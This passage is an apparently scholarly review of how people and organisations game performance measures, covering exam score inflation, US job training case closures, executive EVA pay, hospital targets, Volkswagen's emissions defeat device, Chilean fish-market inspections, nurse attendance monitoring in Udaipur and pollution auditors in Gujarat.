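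If the boundaries reflected real changes in performance, scripts at the same grade should have improved where boundaries rose and got worse where they fell. Seven of the eight sets of scripts broadly fit this pattern. Religious studies scripts were better in 2013 than in 2011 but had not improved further by 2015. In one board's mathematics exam, where the boundaries had fallen, the examiners ranked later scripts lower. The exception was geography, where boundaries fell but the examiners thought the scripts had improved. Changes to the exam during those years may explain this.

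The rankings are good but not conclusive evidence that easier papers don't explain the whole pattern. Over half of the examiners who answered a survey found it difficult or very difficult to allow for how hard the papers were. Ofqual had also picked subjects with unusually large changes, so that examiners would have something to detect. And the study covers only the rising part of the sawtooth, because boards had set grades differently before the reforms and Ofqual could not compare the old boundaries with the new ones to look for the initial fall.

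### Learning the syllabus and learning the test

When results rise after an exam reform, the cause may be better teaching rather than gaming. Newton, a researcher at Ofqual, imagines a mathematics test that drops calculus and adds statistics. Teachers stop teaching calculus and start teaching statistics, and their pupils do better as the teachers gain experience with it. He calls this realignment and considers it an inevitable and proper response to a new syllabus. The pupils do know more statistics, but they are not necessarily better mathematicians than earlier pupils who learned calculus instead.

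After a few years, the same teachers may notice that some parts of statistics never appear on the test, and stop teaching those too. This is reallocation, and it counts as gaming because the dropped topics are still on the syllabus. Coaching students in tricks that work only on familiar questions also counts as gaming.

Practice with a new format is harder to classify. Koretz acknowledges that practice makes scores more accurate if a question looks so strange that pupils who know the subject get it wrong. In that case the first year's results were too low, and part of the later rise corrects them. But pupils can also practise a format too much. Newton describes evidence from the testing scholar Lorrie Shepard (1997) that pupils whose teachers had prepared them for a state test could solve problems in the familiar format but not in an unfamiliar one, while a comparison group without that preparation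 could transfer what they knew from one format to the other.

Ofqual could not separate these effects in its data. It thinks familiarity with the test explains more of the early rise than real improvement does, because teachers can raise test-specific knowledge faster than mastery of a whole subject. This is plausible, but teachers with a new syllabus should also learn fastest at the start, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence of gaming.

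### Checking gains against a second test

A better way to detect score inflation is to check whether the gains also appear on a second test that teachers have not prepared pupils for. American researchers often use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that schools rarely prepare pupils for.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, were the first to find score inflation by giving students unfamiliar tests. They tested third graders in what Koretz describes as a large, high-poverty urban district. Four years after the district had changed its testing program, mathematics scores were inflated by half an academic year. According to Ofqual, results had fallen by about the same amount when the new test came in, and seemed to settle after its second round. One would expect the two figures to match if most of the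 recovery came from getting used to the test.

Kentucky is a stronger case because the state legislature had ordered that its new test reflect the content of NAEP. The state rewarded or penalized schools according to their results. Within two years, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average pupil above roughly 77 percent of the original group. Reading scores on NAEP had not risen at all. Koretz and Barron (1998) found that after three years the gains in mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) found a similar gap in Texas. Koretz reports that such gaps are common across states, though not universal.

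A second test is an imperfect check because its content may differ from the first, and pupils may not try hard if the result doesn't matter to them. NAEP also covers only three grades, and not every year. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposes putting the check inside the main exam. Some questions would cover parts of the subject that the exam usually leaves out, and others would ask about familiar content in an unfamiliar style. If pupils improved on the usual questions but not on these, the difference would show how much of the gain came from teaching to the test.

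Without such a check, rising scores are hard to interpret. *Testing's Ups and Downs Predictable* (Hoff, 2000) reports that the share of fourth graders in Washington state who met the mathematics standard rose from 21.4 percent in 1997 to 37.3 percent in 1999, while the share who met the reading standard rose from 42.7 to 59.1 percent. In Maryland, the pass rate rose from 31.7 percent in 1993 to 44.1 percent in 1998, then dipped slightly. Koretz told Hoff that this pattern of rise and decline was "pretty much universal". He attributed Maryland's low start partly to unusual tasks, such as science experiments, that teachers found difficult to explain the first time.

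Washington gained about eight points a year in mathematics. Maryland gained about two and a half, but kept improving for five years. Massachusetts had no significant gain in the second year of its test. Familiarity with the test may have contributed to the gains in every state, but these figures do not show how much, because the article does not compare them with results on another test.

The length of the rise can depend on which figures one uses. When GCSEs replaced O levels in 1988, boards did not yet hold grades steady as they do now. In data Ofqual cites, the share of pupils with at least a C in English rose by about 3 percent a year until 1991, then stayed flat until 1995. In Newton's series, it rose from 44 percent in 1988 to 58 percent in 1994. Lenient grading may account for part of the rise in either series. When examiners setting a grade boundary hesitate between two marks, they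 tend to choose the lower one, and the next year's examiners start from there.

In most of the estimates, the fast part of the rise still lasts between two and four years. English syllabuses usually last five to ten years, so a fixed replacement schedule like the one in Li and colleagues' model would have to replace them much more often to prevent most of the gain from familiarity.

### Whether lax security explains score inflation

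Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, thinks its supporters have blamed the wrong thing. His paper *The Source of Lake Wobegon* starts from a 1987 report by John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, that pupils in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial elementary tests. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. School districts bought these tests and ran them without outside supervision. Teachers could look at the questions beforehand, give pupils extra time and use the same version year after year.

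According to Phelps, only one of the tests in Cannell's data had formal consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. Researchers called the others "high stakes" only because they used the term for any test whose results appeared in the newspapers. He concludes that lax security inflates scores, whatever the stakes. He also complains that the 1991 study names neither the district nor the tests, which makes it hard to check.

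Phelps is right that scores can inflate without formal sanctions, and Koretz agrees, so part of the dispute is about what to call the pressure that teachers feel. Phelps's stronger claim, that lax test security causes inflation, rests on a comparison between states. He roughly measures inflation by taking how far a state's scores were above the national midpoint and subtracting the advantage its pupils also showed on NAEP.

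| States in Phelps's comparison | Average inflation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lax security (12 states) | 10.6 |
| Moderate security (5 states) | 9.7 |
| Tight security (6 states) | 8.9 |
| No high-stakes test (12 states) | 8.2 |
| High-stakes test (13 states) | 11.4 |

Inflation was 1.7 points higher in states with lax security than in states with tight security, as Phelps expects. But it was 3.2 points higher in states with a high-stakes test than in states without one, as his opponents expect. Phelps notes that the second difference is not statistically significant, and with so few states the first is no more reliable. States with tight security were also more likely to have a high-stakes test (eight of ten, compared with four of the nineteen with lax security). If high stakes raise inflation and tight security lowers it, each effect would partly hide the other.

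More fundamentally, Phelps's figures cannot show how high stakes affect scores on the high-stakes test itself, which is what researchers measured in Kentucky. The inflated scores came almost entirely from low-stakes tests, and he sorted the states by whether they also ran a different, high-stakes test.

Phelps's better argument comes from research on coaching for the SAT, the American college entrance test. A review of 21 studies found that coaching raised scores by only 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal section and 0.16 on mathematics. Koretz's critics can reasonably ask how coaching could then have produced Kentucky's gap of three-quarters of a standard deviation. But results from short commercial courses are weak evidence of what a school can do when it rearranges a whole year of lessons around a test. Shifting lesson time toward tested material could have a much larger effect than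 practice with question formats.

The best evidence that poor security wasn't the only cause is probably Jennings and Bearak's finding about heavily tested standards. Someone who leaks a paper or corrects pupils' answers has no obvious reason to favor the topics that carried most weight in earlier years, but a teacher who plans lessons from past papers does. Koretz and Béguin's check would also help, because coaching would raise results mainly on the usual questions, while a teacher who had seen the whole paper could raise them on the unusual ones too.

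### Scores just short of a pass in New York

Lax control of marking clearly inflated scores on New York's Regents exams, which pupils take to graduate from high school. Teachers marked the exams of pupils at their own schools, and the state required them to re-mark any paper that fell just short of a pass. Thomas Dee and colleagues found that graders had raised about 40 percent of the scores just below the pass mark, according to *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016).

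The researchers could detect that graders were raising marks because roughly as many pupils should otherwise get 64 as 65, the lowest passing mark. In English, pupils were five times as likely to get 65 as 64, and in history they were 14 times as likely. The exams included written answers, so graders could find another point to award.

Dee thinks that most graders wanted to help pupils they knew graduate. Pressure on schools doesn't seem to have been the motive, because the pattern was essentially the same before and after No Child Left Behind, the 2002 federal law that increased that pressure. A lifted score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 22 percentage points, but made some pupils less likely to earn the state's advanced diploma. Dee attributes this to pupils who barely passed never going back over material they needed for harder courses.

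After 2011, New York stopped schools from re-marking near misses and barred teachers from marking their own school's pupils. By the time of the 2016 study, almost all signs of manipulation had disappeared from the results, though Andrews does not give a year-by-year count.

To do this, graders only needed to know the pass mark and have the paper in front of them, so a first-time marker could do it as well as a veteran who had seen years of past papers. New questions would have made no difference. The reforms worked because they stopped teachers from marking the papers of pupils they knew, and more experience with the exam would not give teachers that opportunity back.

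## Performance records in job training, hospitals, firms and car testing

For years, job training centers in the United States could choose the day on which a trainee's result counted, though they could not alter the result itself the way New York's graders did.

The centers worked under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, which aimed to raise poor people's earnings by teaching them skills. The program had a budget of nearly $4 billion and served almost a million people a year, according to Martínez-Moyano and Marschke's *Exploring Change in Organizational Rule Systems*. More than 620 local centers ran it, and they had wide discretion over whom to admit and how to train them.

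Measuring the effect of training on long-term earnings is slow and expensive. One experiment kept a random group of accepted applicants out of the program for eighteen months. It covered only 16 centers, took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The Department of Labor therefore relied mainly on the employment rate at termination, the share of trainees who had a job on the day the center closed their case. Centers that beat their standard for the year received a modest budget increase.

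### Choosing the day that counts

Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, trace the problem to an earlier program, which let centers close a case whenever they liked. The department noticed that some cases stayed open for two or three years after the person's last contact with a center. Closing the case of someone without a job would have recorded a failure. If centers were gaming the measure, they had no financial incentive to do so, because the earlier program didn't pay for good figures. Neglected paperwork could also explain some of the old cases.

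Under the new program, centers had to close a case once a trainee had gone 90 days without services, but they could close it sooner. Suppose a trainee finishes her course on 1 March without a job. If the center closes her case that day, she counts as a failure. If it waits and she finds work on 10 April, it can close the case that day and record a success, even if she loses the job in May. If she already has a job on 1 March, the center protects its score by closing her case at once, since she might later lose the job. About a quarter of trainees who were employed when their case closed no longer had the same job three months later.

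On average, centers timed their closings this way. The practice raised the employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 percent, as Courty and Marschke report in a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011).

A caseworker who cared only about trainees might also wait, and use the extra weeks to help them find a job. To rule out this explanation, Courty and Marschke looked at the end of the fiscal year, when each center's count went back to zero. By then a center usually had some trainees who had finished but were out of work, and it could often choose in which year to close their cases. Suppose the standard is 64 percent, and a center has closed 200 cases and has ten such trainees left.

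| Employed, out of 200 | Rate so far | Rate if the center closes all ten cases | Best choice for the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 70% | 66.7% | Close all ten, since it still passes |
| 130 | 65% | 61.9% | Close three and carry seven into the new year |
| 120 | 60% | 57.1% | Close all ten, since it has already failed |

The trainees' needs are the same in all three rows, yet centers closed the cases of unemployed trainees sooner when the centers were far above or far below their performance standard. This is strong evidence that centers timed the closures to manage their measured performance.

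The evidence that timing harmed trainees is less clear. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) conclude that timing took resources away from training, partly because the centers that did it most had the smallest earnings gains. But poor management could explain both the timing and the small gains. Their finding that centers were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the program year, is harder to explain without gaming.

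### New rules and new responses

In 1990 the department began to phase out measures based on the closing day. Federal investigations had suggested that those measures led centers to favor quick job placement over training with lasting value. The new measures covered the three months after a case closed and included how many weeks a person worked and how much they earned, so the choice of closing day mattered much less.

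In early 1994, Courty and Marschke asked managers by telephone what their centers did during those three months. Nine of the eleven who answered said that case managers had begun tracking people until the period ended. One center called former trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 to check whether they were "ready for follow-up survey". Others paid for childcare or transportation, or pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. None of the centers stayed in touch after the three months.

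Some of this help was probably useful, but centers timed it to suit the measure. The survey was small, and most managers answered from memory. Still, it suggests that many centers had adapted within four years. This is not surprising, because they knew the new date in advance, and a manager needs little experience to think of phoning people just before it.

The department found it harder to foresee the effects of its own changes. In 1990 it also dropped a measure of cost per employed trainee because it believed the measure discouraged longer courses. Sellers of classroom training had lobbied for the same change. Marschke later found that the new employment measures encouraged training that raised earnings, but that dropping the cost measure offset the benefit. Centers offered more classroom vocational training, which the cost measure had apparently discouraged. This was the longest and most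 expensive of the main kinds of training, and it raised earnings the least.

In 2000 a successor program extended the follow-up period to six months and added a comparison of earnings before and after training. This comparison is also flawed, because people tend to enroll just after their earnings have dipped, and their earnings would probably rise again without any training. In 2002, federal auditors reported that the need to meet targets might still be determining who received services. In a review, the economist Smith concludes that the standards of the 1982 program did little to improve its effect on employment and earnings, but led to attempts to game them.

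Courty and Marschke read this history as trial and error, in which the department sets a measure, centers learn to game it, and the department finds out and revises it. They concede that politics or lobbying could explain some of the changes. If they are right, the department learned slowly, since its major revisions came eight and eighteen years after the act. They suggest checking employment on a random day within a long window. This would make it harder for centers to gain from knowing the evaluator, as randomly replacing measures would, but the department could keep the same measure.

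### Whether a reward spoils a measure

The 90-day rule left traces that researchers could look for, but most gaming does not. In *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, Courty and Marschke (2008) propose a test that works even when researchers don't know how people are gaming a measure. Researchers compare the measure's correlation with the true goal before and after the measure is tied to rewards. If insiders are gaming the measure, the correlation should fall.

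Suppose a center's score is the true effect of its training plus luck, and the two have equal variance across centers. The correlation between score and true effect is then 0.71. Once the score brings a reward, some centers game it and others do not. If gaming adds twice as much variance as luck does and is unrelated to how well a center trains people, the correlation falls to 0.5.

If every center inflated its score by the same amount, however, the correlation would stay at 0.71, so the test can miss gaming that everyone has learned. If a single method of gaming spread through the centers, the correlation would fall until half of them used it, then rise again as the rest adopted it. A researcher who compared only the start and the end might see no change in the correlation.

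Courty and Marschke applied the test to the follow-up measures of 1990. In a later summary, they report only "some evidence" that the correlation fell. Sloof and van Praag call the support weak in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2014), and apply the same idea to companies that changed how they paid their executives.

These companies had adopted Economic Value Added (EVA), which is profit after tax minus a charge for the capital the company uses. A company that earns $15 million on $100 million of capital, with a charge of 10 percent, has an EVA of $5 million. Executives can raise this year's figure by putting off an investment that would pay off only later. Sloof and van Praag calculated a simplified version of EVA from published accounts and checked how closely its yearly changes followed shareholders' returns in the eight years before and after each company adopted EVA.

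| Group | Correlation before | Correlation after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 adopters | 0.295 | 0.070 | −0.225 |
| Non-adopters of similar size and industry | 0.012 | 0.104 | +0.092 |
| 31 adopters | 0.232 | 0.006 | −0.226 |
| Non-adopters with a similar earlier correlation | 0.236 | 0.173 | −0.062 |

In the first comparison, the correlation between EVA and shareholder returns fell by about 0.32 relative to similar companies. But companies were more likely to adopt EVA if it had closely tracked their shareholders' returns, and an unusually high correlation tends to fall anyway. The second comparison adjusts for this, which halves the estimate to 0.16. With ten-year periods the estimate is only 0.09, which could be due to chance. Rewarding EVA probably weakened it as a measure, but by much less than the first estimate.

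Sloof and van Praag also conclude that executives were gaming EVA, not merely putting the wrong amount of effort into useful work. They base this on a fall in covariance, which, unlike correlation, also depends on how much the two quantities vary. This evidence is weaker because, in the eight-year comparisons, the covariance did not fall significantly among adopters, and most of the difference came from a rise among companies that had not adopted EVA.

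### Hospital targets and peer reviews

In England, the government judged public hospitals partly by how long patients waited. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described the result in 2006 as "hitting the target and missing the point", a phrase that Heckman and colleagues quote. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours of arrival, so some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the target. Reported waits fell a great deal, but examples like this do not show how much of the improvement was real.

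Li and colleagues, drawing on Hood's work, say that hospitals gradually learned to meet their indicators through "creative compliance", sometimes with new procedures that seriously damaged care. However, an anecdote about ambulances does not show when each hospital began the practice.

Public report cards rated American hospitals on how their patients fared. A 2003 study by Dranove and colleagues, summarized by Courty and Marschke, found that after the cards appeared, providers took on patients who were less severely ill. It was obvious from the start that healthier patients would produce better results, so providers had little reason to wait until they were familiar with the cards before gaming them.

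General Electric's peer ratings are probably the most quoted example of a measure that worked at first and then stopped working. Under Jack Welch, its chief executive until 2001, the company had colleagues rate its managers. According to Li and colleagues, who draw on Welch's memoir, the ratings helped to separate good managers from bad ones for the first few years. Then employees learned to give each other favorable reviews, so everyone was rated well.

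This account comes from Welch, who was in charge, and there is no published series of ratings to check it against. Employees could see at once that praise helps a colleague, but one who rated everyone generously gained nothing unless the others did the same. So even if Welch remembered the delay correctly, people may have been waiting for enough colleagues to join in, as rioters do in Granovetter's model, rather than taking years to understand the system. Ratings could then have stayed honest for years and become useless within a few months.

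Li and colleagues also cite a case at the Federal Bureau of Investigation in the late 2000s. Headquarters held new sessions to assess progress, and field office staff learned to give the answers headquarters would accept, regardless of the facts. Each office could learn this on its own from how headquarters reacted to its previous answers.

### Laboratory tests and the road

Europe's fuel test for cars is more like a school exam, because carmakers can prepare for it. They run each new model through a fixed driving cycle in a laboratory, and the result affects taxes and whether the carmaker meets European Union limits on carbon dioxide. Drivers' own fuel records provide a second measure, which carmakers have not prepared for.

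The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, has compared fuel use on the road and in the laboratory for cars sold since 2001. New cars used about 8 percent more fuel on the road in 2001. The gap reached about 38 percent in 2013 and 42 percent in 2015, then fell to about 39 percent in 2017. A more realistic test replaced the old one in 2017 and 2018. Measured against the new test, the gap was about 8 percent for cars sold in 2018 and grew to about 14 percent by 2022.

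This looks like the sawtooth pattern in exam results, though the rise before 2017 lasted far longer than the two to four years typical of schools. One reason may be that carmakers had many small methods to find, such as fitting low-resistance tires or starting the test with a full battery, each of which might improve the result by only a few percent. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, used data on Dutch drivers' fuel purchases and also found a large increase in gaming. Rewards also changed when the European Union introduced binding carbon limits partway through the period. Some of the gap has causes other than gaming, such as drivers' use of air conditioning, which was off during the old test.

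Volkswagen used a single method, a software defeat device, to cheat on tests for a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides. The software in its diesel cars detected laboratory test conditions and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, it let emissions rise far above the legal limit. American regulators exposed the practice in September 2015, but the affected American models went back to 2009. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

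Each of those cars left the factory already able to pass the test by gaming it. Engineers had to develop the method only once, and copying it to another car took almost no extra work. The number of cars with the software therefore follows sales and doesn't measure how long the engineers took to learn to game the test.

### Who changed, and how they learned

The Volkswagen case is unusual because criminal investigators could ask who did what. In its 2017 guilty plea in the United States, the company admitted that employees had begun designing the software in 2006 and had borrowed the idea from Audi, another of its brands. Emissions records would not have shown when the work began or where the idea came from.

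The job training records come closest to this level of detail because they give the date each case was closed. In principle, one could look for the month when each center began to delay closing the cases of unemployed trainees. The 58.3 percent figure can't show this because it is an average across centers, from data gathered after the 90-day rule took effect. Some centers may have timed their closings from the first day, since the earlier program had already let them delay bad results. Others may have learned from a neighboring center or from a manager who had moved between centers.

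The EVA figures have the same problem. An eight-year correlation does not show whether executives began gaming the measure in their first bonus year or much later. It also does not show whether they worked out the method from their own accounts or heard it from a consultant.

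## Experiments that varied inspections and incentives

Companies choose whether to reward executives on EVA, but in an experiment, researchers assign the kind of evaluation at random. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the evaluation is the likely cause. Researchers can also observe what insiders do when no inspector is around, which company accounts don't record.

### A trial in Chilean fish markets

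The paper that models the hake vendor also reports an experiment, which Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak ran with Chile's national fish service during the ban of September 2015. Chilean fish vendors sell at outdoor neighborhood markets, and each group of vendors moves between several markets on a fixed weekly schedule. A vendor might sell at one market on Sundays and Wednesdays and at another on Tuesdays and Fridays. The researchers call each group a circuit. They studied 106 circuits in Chile's five central regions, leaving out the capital.

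They chose 83 of the circuits at random for inspections. On each visit, two officials were to search every fish stall in a market by their usual procedure, and nobody had told them about the study. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Vendors knew about the ban before the trial began.

The inspections differed in predictability and frequency. In 39 circuits the inspectors were supposed to keep to a timetable, such as every Tuesday at 10 a.m., while in the other 44 the researchers picked the day at random each week. Across both groups, 49 circuits were due one visit a week and 34 were due two.

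Vendors had reason to lie to a researcher about illegal sales, so 29 trained mystery shoppers tried to buy hake from them. Most of the shoppers were women between 40 and 50, like the typical customer. They made about 900 visits to stalls that September and asked for hake even when they couldn't see any. The researchers never told the government which vendors had sold the shoppers hake.

The shoppers found that vendors evaded the inspectors in two ways. Some hid the hake, often in a cooler behind their price board. Others put it on ice and claimed it was frozen fish caught in August, before the ban. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine a vendor who told this story. Many of these vendors admitted to the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell fish described as frozen.

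Evasion made the inspections look more effective than they were. In circuits that had inspections but no publicity campaign, the share of stalls with fresh hake on display fell by 17.8 percentage points more than in the comparison group. When the researchers also counted hidden and "frozen" hake, the extra fall was 13.0 points, which could be due to chance. The inspectors' own records would have been even more misleading, because the inspectors reported illegal hake at 11 percent of the stalls they inspected, about a third of the share that the shoppers found.

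The type of inspection made a large difference. Each pair of rows in the table below divides the same 83 circuits in a different way. The effects include hake in any form and are falls in addition to the 36-point fall in the comparison group.

| Planned inspections | Circuits | Average visits recorded | Effect on the share of stalls selling hake | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 39 | 2.4 | −6.0 points | $13.11 |
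| Unpredictable | 44 | 2.7 | −19.2 points | $4.51 |
| Once a week | 49 | 1.4 | −16.2 points | $4.13 |
| Twice a week | 34 | 4.1 | −7.0 points | $17.79 |

If predictability made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the first two rows would occur by chance less than 4 percent of the time (p = 0.036). The two groups received nearly the same number of visits, so the timing of the visits probably explains the gap. Unpredictable visits cost the fish service about 10 percent more because it had to keep staff available, but they cost far less per fish saved.

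The evidence on frequency is much weaker. Two visits a week did worse than one, as the model predicts for a ban this short, but a gap this large would occur by chance about 28 percent of the time even if frequency made no difference. VoxDev's *Catch and release* (2021), a summary for a general audience, presents the benefit of less frequent inspection as established, which the trial doesn't justify. A safer conclusion is that the extra visits produced no visible improvement.

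Both comparisons are between planned schedules, which the inspectors did not fully follow. According to their logbooks, which may omit some visits, they never visited 31 percent of the circuits they were supposed to inspect, and they visited 22 percent of those they were supposed to leave alone.

### How the vendors adapted

Hiding and "freezing" were unusual at the start of September. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits did one or the other, and after a fourth visit almost all of them did.

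These percentages leave out vendors who had stopped selling hake, so they can rise without anyone learning to evade. Suppose 40 out of 100 stalls sell hake and 10 of them hide it, which is 25 percent. If 25 of the 30 open sellers stop selling it, the figure rises to 67 percent, even though the same 10 vendors are hiding it. Once inspections had begun, the shoppers found "frozen" hake at 7.2 percent of all stalls in inspected circuits and hidden hake at 3.2 percent. When Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak counted every stall, evasion still grew from week to week, so more vendors apparently took it up, but they were always a small minority.

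The figure for the fourth visit is also based on few stalls. The average inspected circuit had only 2.5 recorded visits. Most vendors who had four must have had the last one late in the month, so it is hard to separate the effect of the fourth visit from the effect of having had three weeks to think about the ban. The share of evaders dips after three visits, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of stalls still selling.

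Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak registered the trial before they had any data, but they did not specify these tests of learning in advance or foresee the trick with the ice. Researchers who choose their tests after seeing the data are more likely to find a pattern that is due to chance. The results on how vendors learned are therefore weaker evidence than the comparison between predictable and unpredictable visits.

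It is also unclear whether vendors learned from being inspected themselves. A few vendors in uninspected circuits were already selling "frozen" hake in the first week of September, before the program had properly started, so they had not needed repeated inspections to think of the trick. They stopped later in the month, and seem to have learned that they didn't need it as the weeks passed without an inspector.

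Vendors in uninspected markets may have heard about the inspectors from colleagues. After the inspections began, 4 percent of vendors in uninspected markets within 10 kilometers of an inspected circuit hid or "froze" hake, while none did in uninspected markets farther away (p = 0.02). This looks like news or a method spreading from market to market, which the model does not include. However, both groups are small, because only 23 circuits were meant to go uninspected. The inspectors' stray visits also went mostly to markets near the fish service's regional offices, so some of the nearby vendors may have been reacting to inspections of their own. The researchers also asked vendors who they knew in other circuits. Hake was 7 percentage points less common in uninspected markets where somebody knew an inspected vendor, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

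Predictable visits may also have failed because vendors moved their sales to unvisited markets, as they do in the model. In circuits with more than two markets, hake sales in unvisited markets rose by 27 points relative to visited ones between the first and second halves of the month. But sales in the unvisited markets started about 30 points lower, so the two were roughly level by the second half. The fish service chose which market in a circuit to visit. If it sent inspectors to the worst markets and the visits deterred some sales there, the figures would look the same even if no vendor moved fish. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak put this analysis in an appendix and call it only suggestive.

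The trial also included a campaign of letters, flyers and posters that asked the public not to buy hake in September. It reduced sales by about 13 points at a cost of $4.98 per fish. In circuits that had only the campaign, the shoppers found no hidden or "frozen" hake. Vendors can hide fish from inspectors but still have to show it to customers to sell it. The government expanded the campaign the following year, although unpredictable inspections had been slightly cheaper per fish. The researchers think this was the right choice, because vendors would probably have found new ways around the inspections.

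### Nurses and their supervisors in Udaipur

The ban lasted only a month, too short to show whether an inspection scheme keeps working. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, followed such a scheme for well over a year. In Udaipur, a district in Rajasthan, India, rural health centers were closed 56 percent of the time in 2002 and 2003, mostly because the nurse had not come to work. Seva Mandir, a local charity, offered to monitor attendance, and the district administration agreed to punish the nurses who were absent most often.

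At 9 a.m., around midday and at 3 p.m., each nurse had to sign a register and stamp it with a machine that printed the date and time. From February 2006, a nurse who missed more than half of her monitored days in a month was supposed to lose pay for each absence, and to be suspended after a second such month. At centers with one nurse, Seva Mandir monitored only Mondays. It randomly picked 33 of these centers to monitor and left 39 unmonitored. The researchers measured the effect separately, through unannounced visits to check whether the nurse was there.

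| Period | Nurses present on Mondays, monitored centers | Nurses present on Mondays, other centers |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |
| July 2007 | about 25% | about 35% |

Attendance at the monitored centers was at first about twice as high as at the unmonitored ones, though the researchers only began checking the unmonitored centers in September. This difference had disappeared by the following summer. At a second group of centers, where Seva Mandir monitored an additional nurse three days a week, the difference lasted longer but had also disappeared by July 2007. Banerjee and colleagues write in one passage that the program had completely failed 16 months after it started, and in another that it had done so after 18 months.

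Nurses came to work less often, but the number of absences in the official records did not rise. The records instead showed more "exempt days", when a nurse was supposedly on duty elsewhere, and more days when her machine was out of order.

Exempt days counted as attendance. Suppose a nurse comes to work on one Monday out of four. Her three absences would cost her three days' pay. But if her supervisors accept that she was doing a survey on one of the missed days and vaccinating children on another, she has only one recorded absence and loses nothing.

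Nurses could get out of stamping the register, without anyone else's help, by breaking their machines. A nurse with a broken machine didn't have to stamp until Seva Mandir had repaired or replaced it, which the charity couldn't do until it found her at the center, and finding her took longer and longer. Some machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall, and the nurses had told Seva Mandir that they would break them. In September 2007 the charity closed this loophole by having nurses take broken machines to a nearby office and collect them within three days.

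Exempt days required the health administration's help, since only a nurse's supervisors could grant or check them. Seva Mandir sent the supervisors' superior, the district's chief medical officer, graphs that showed exempt days increasing. Banerjee and colleagues asked for the administration's list of exempt days, but the officials who had it would not share it. The researchers could confirm that the number of official meetings had not gone up. Reported fieldwork had increased, but nobody could verify it. Some excuses that the head of the health administration had earlier ruled out also reappeared in the registers.

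According to Banerjee and colleagues, the health administration undid its own scheme by granting exemptions. The head of the district had proposed the incentives, so health officials could hardly refuse them, but those officials had to face the nurses' complaints. Canceling the scheme would have been embarrassing because it only required nurses to turn up half the time. Exemptions let the officials comply on paper, and since nobody was breaking a rule, the head of the district had no grounds for disciplining anyone.

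So the eighteen months are a poor estimate of how long insiders take to understand an evaluator. The nurses knew from the start how to break a machine, and asking for an exemption takes no special insight. The length of the decline probably depended more on how quickly nurses and officials discovered that nobody would object. The published averages don't show whether each nurse cut back gradually or stopped coming once her supervisor had excused her a few times.

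Seva Mandir had earlier halved teacher absence in its schools by combining strict monitoring with pay linked to attendance. Banerjee and colleagues describe that program as much more sustained than the one for nurses. The charity ran the schools itself and wanted the teachers to come to work, whereas the nurses' supervisors apparently did not care much either way. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that such incentives quickly collapse if supervisors have any discretion over how to apply them. *Deal with the Devil* (2014), a set of slides on a later scheme to monitor doctors and other staff at Indian health centers, reports that local health officers were similarly uninterested. They expected doctors to be present only half the time and did not consider attendance when they ranked their staff.

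Even while the scheme worked and nurses were in the centers more often, the number of patients did not rise. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people may have given up on public health care, or may not have wanted the kind it offered.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In Udaipur, the supervisors had no reason to apply the rules strictly. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, that gave evaluators a reason to be accurate.

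Since 1996, industrial plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visit in three seasons, measure the plant's emissions and report them to the state regulator. But the plant chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high emissions may lose a customer. Many audits cost less than proper measurements would have, which suggests that auditors were making up some of the numbers. The regulator also thought the reports were unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

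The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit such an audit. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed the arrangement in several ways at once. They assigned each plant an auditor it had to accept. From a central fund, they paid the auditors a flat fee high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit. Independent engineers repeated 20 percent of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also learned that their pay would depend on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

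To measure false reporting under the old system, the researchers had the same engineers check a random sample of the other plants. At these plants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely put the plant within the legal limit. Many false readings were just under the limit, presumably because a plant that passed by a wide margin would attract more attention. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report compliance falsely, which lowers the rate to about 6 percent.

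Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and the result holds when the researchers compare the same auditor's reports across the two groups. These auditors knew just as much about the regulator, the instruments and the legal limits at one plant as at the other, but they reported more honestly at the plants that couldn't replace them. Familiarity with an evaluator may be necessary for some kinds of gaming, but it isn't sufficient. Someone who saw only the honest reports might have concluded that these auditors didn't know how to cheat.

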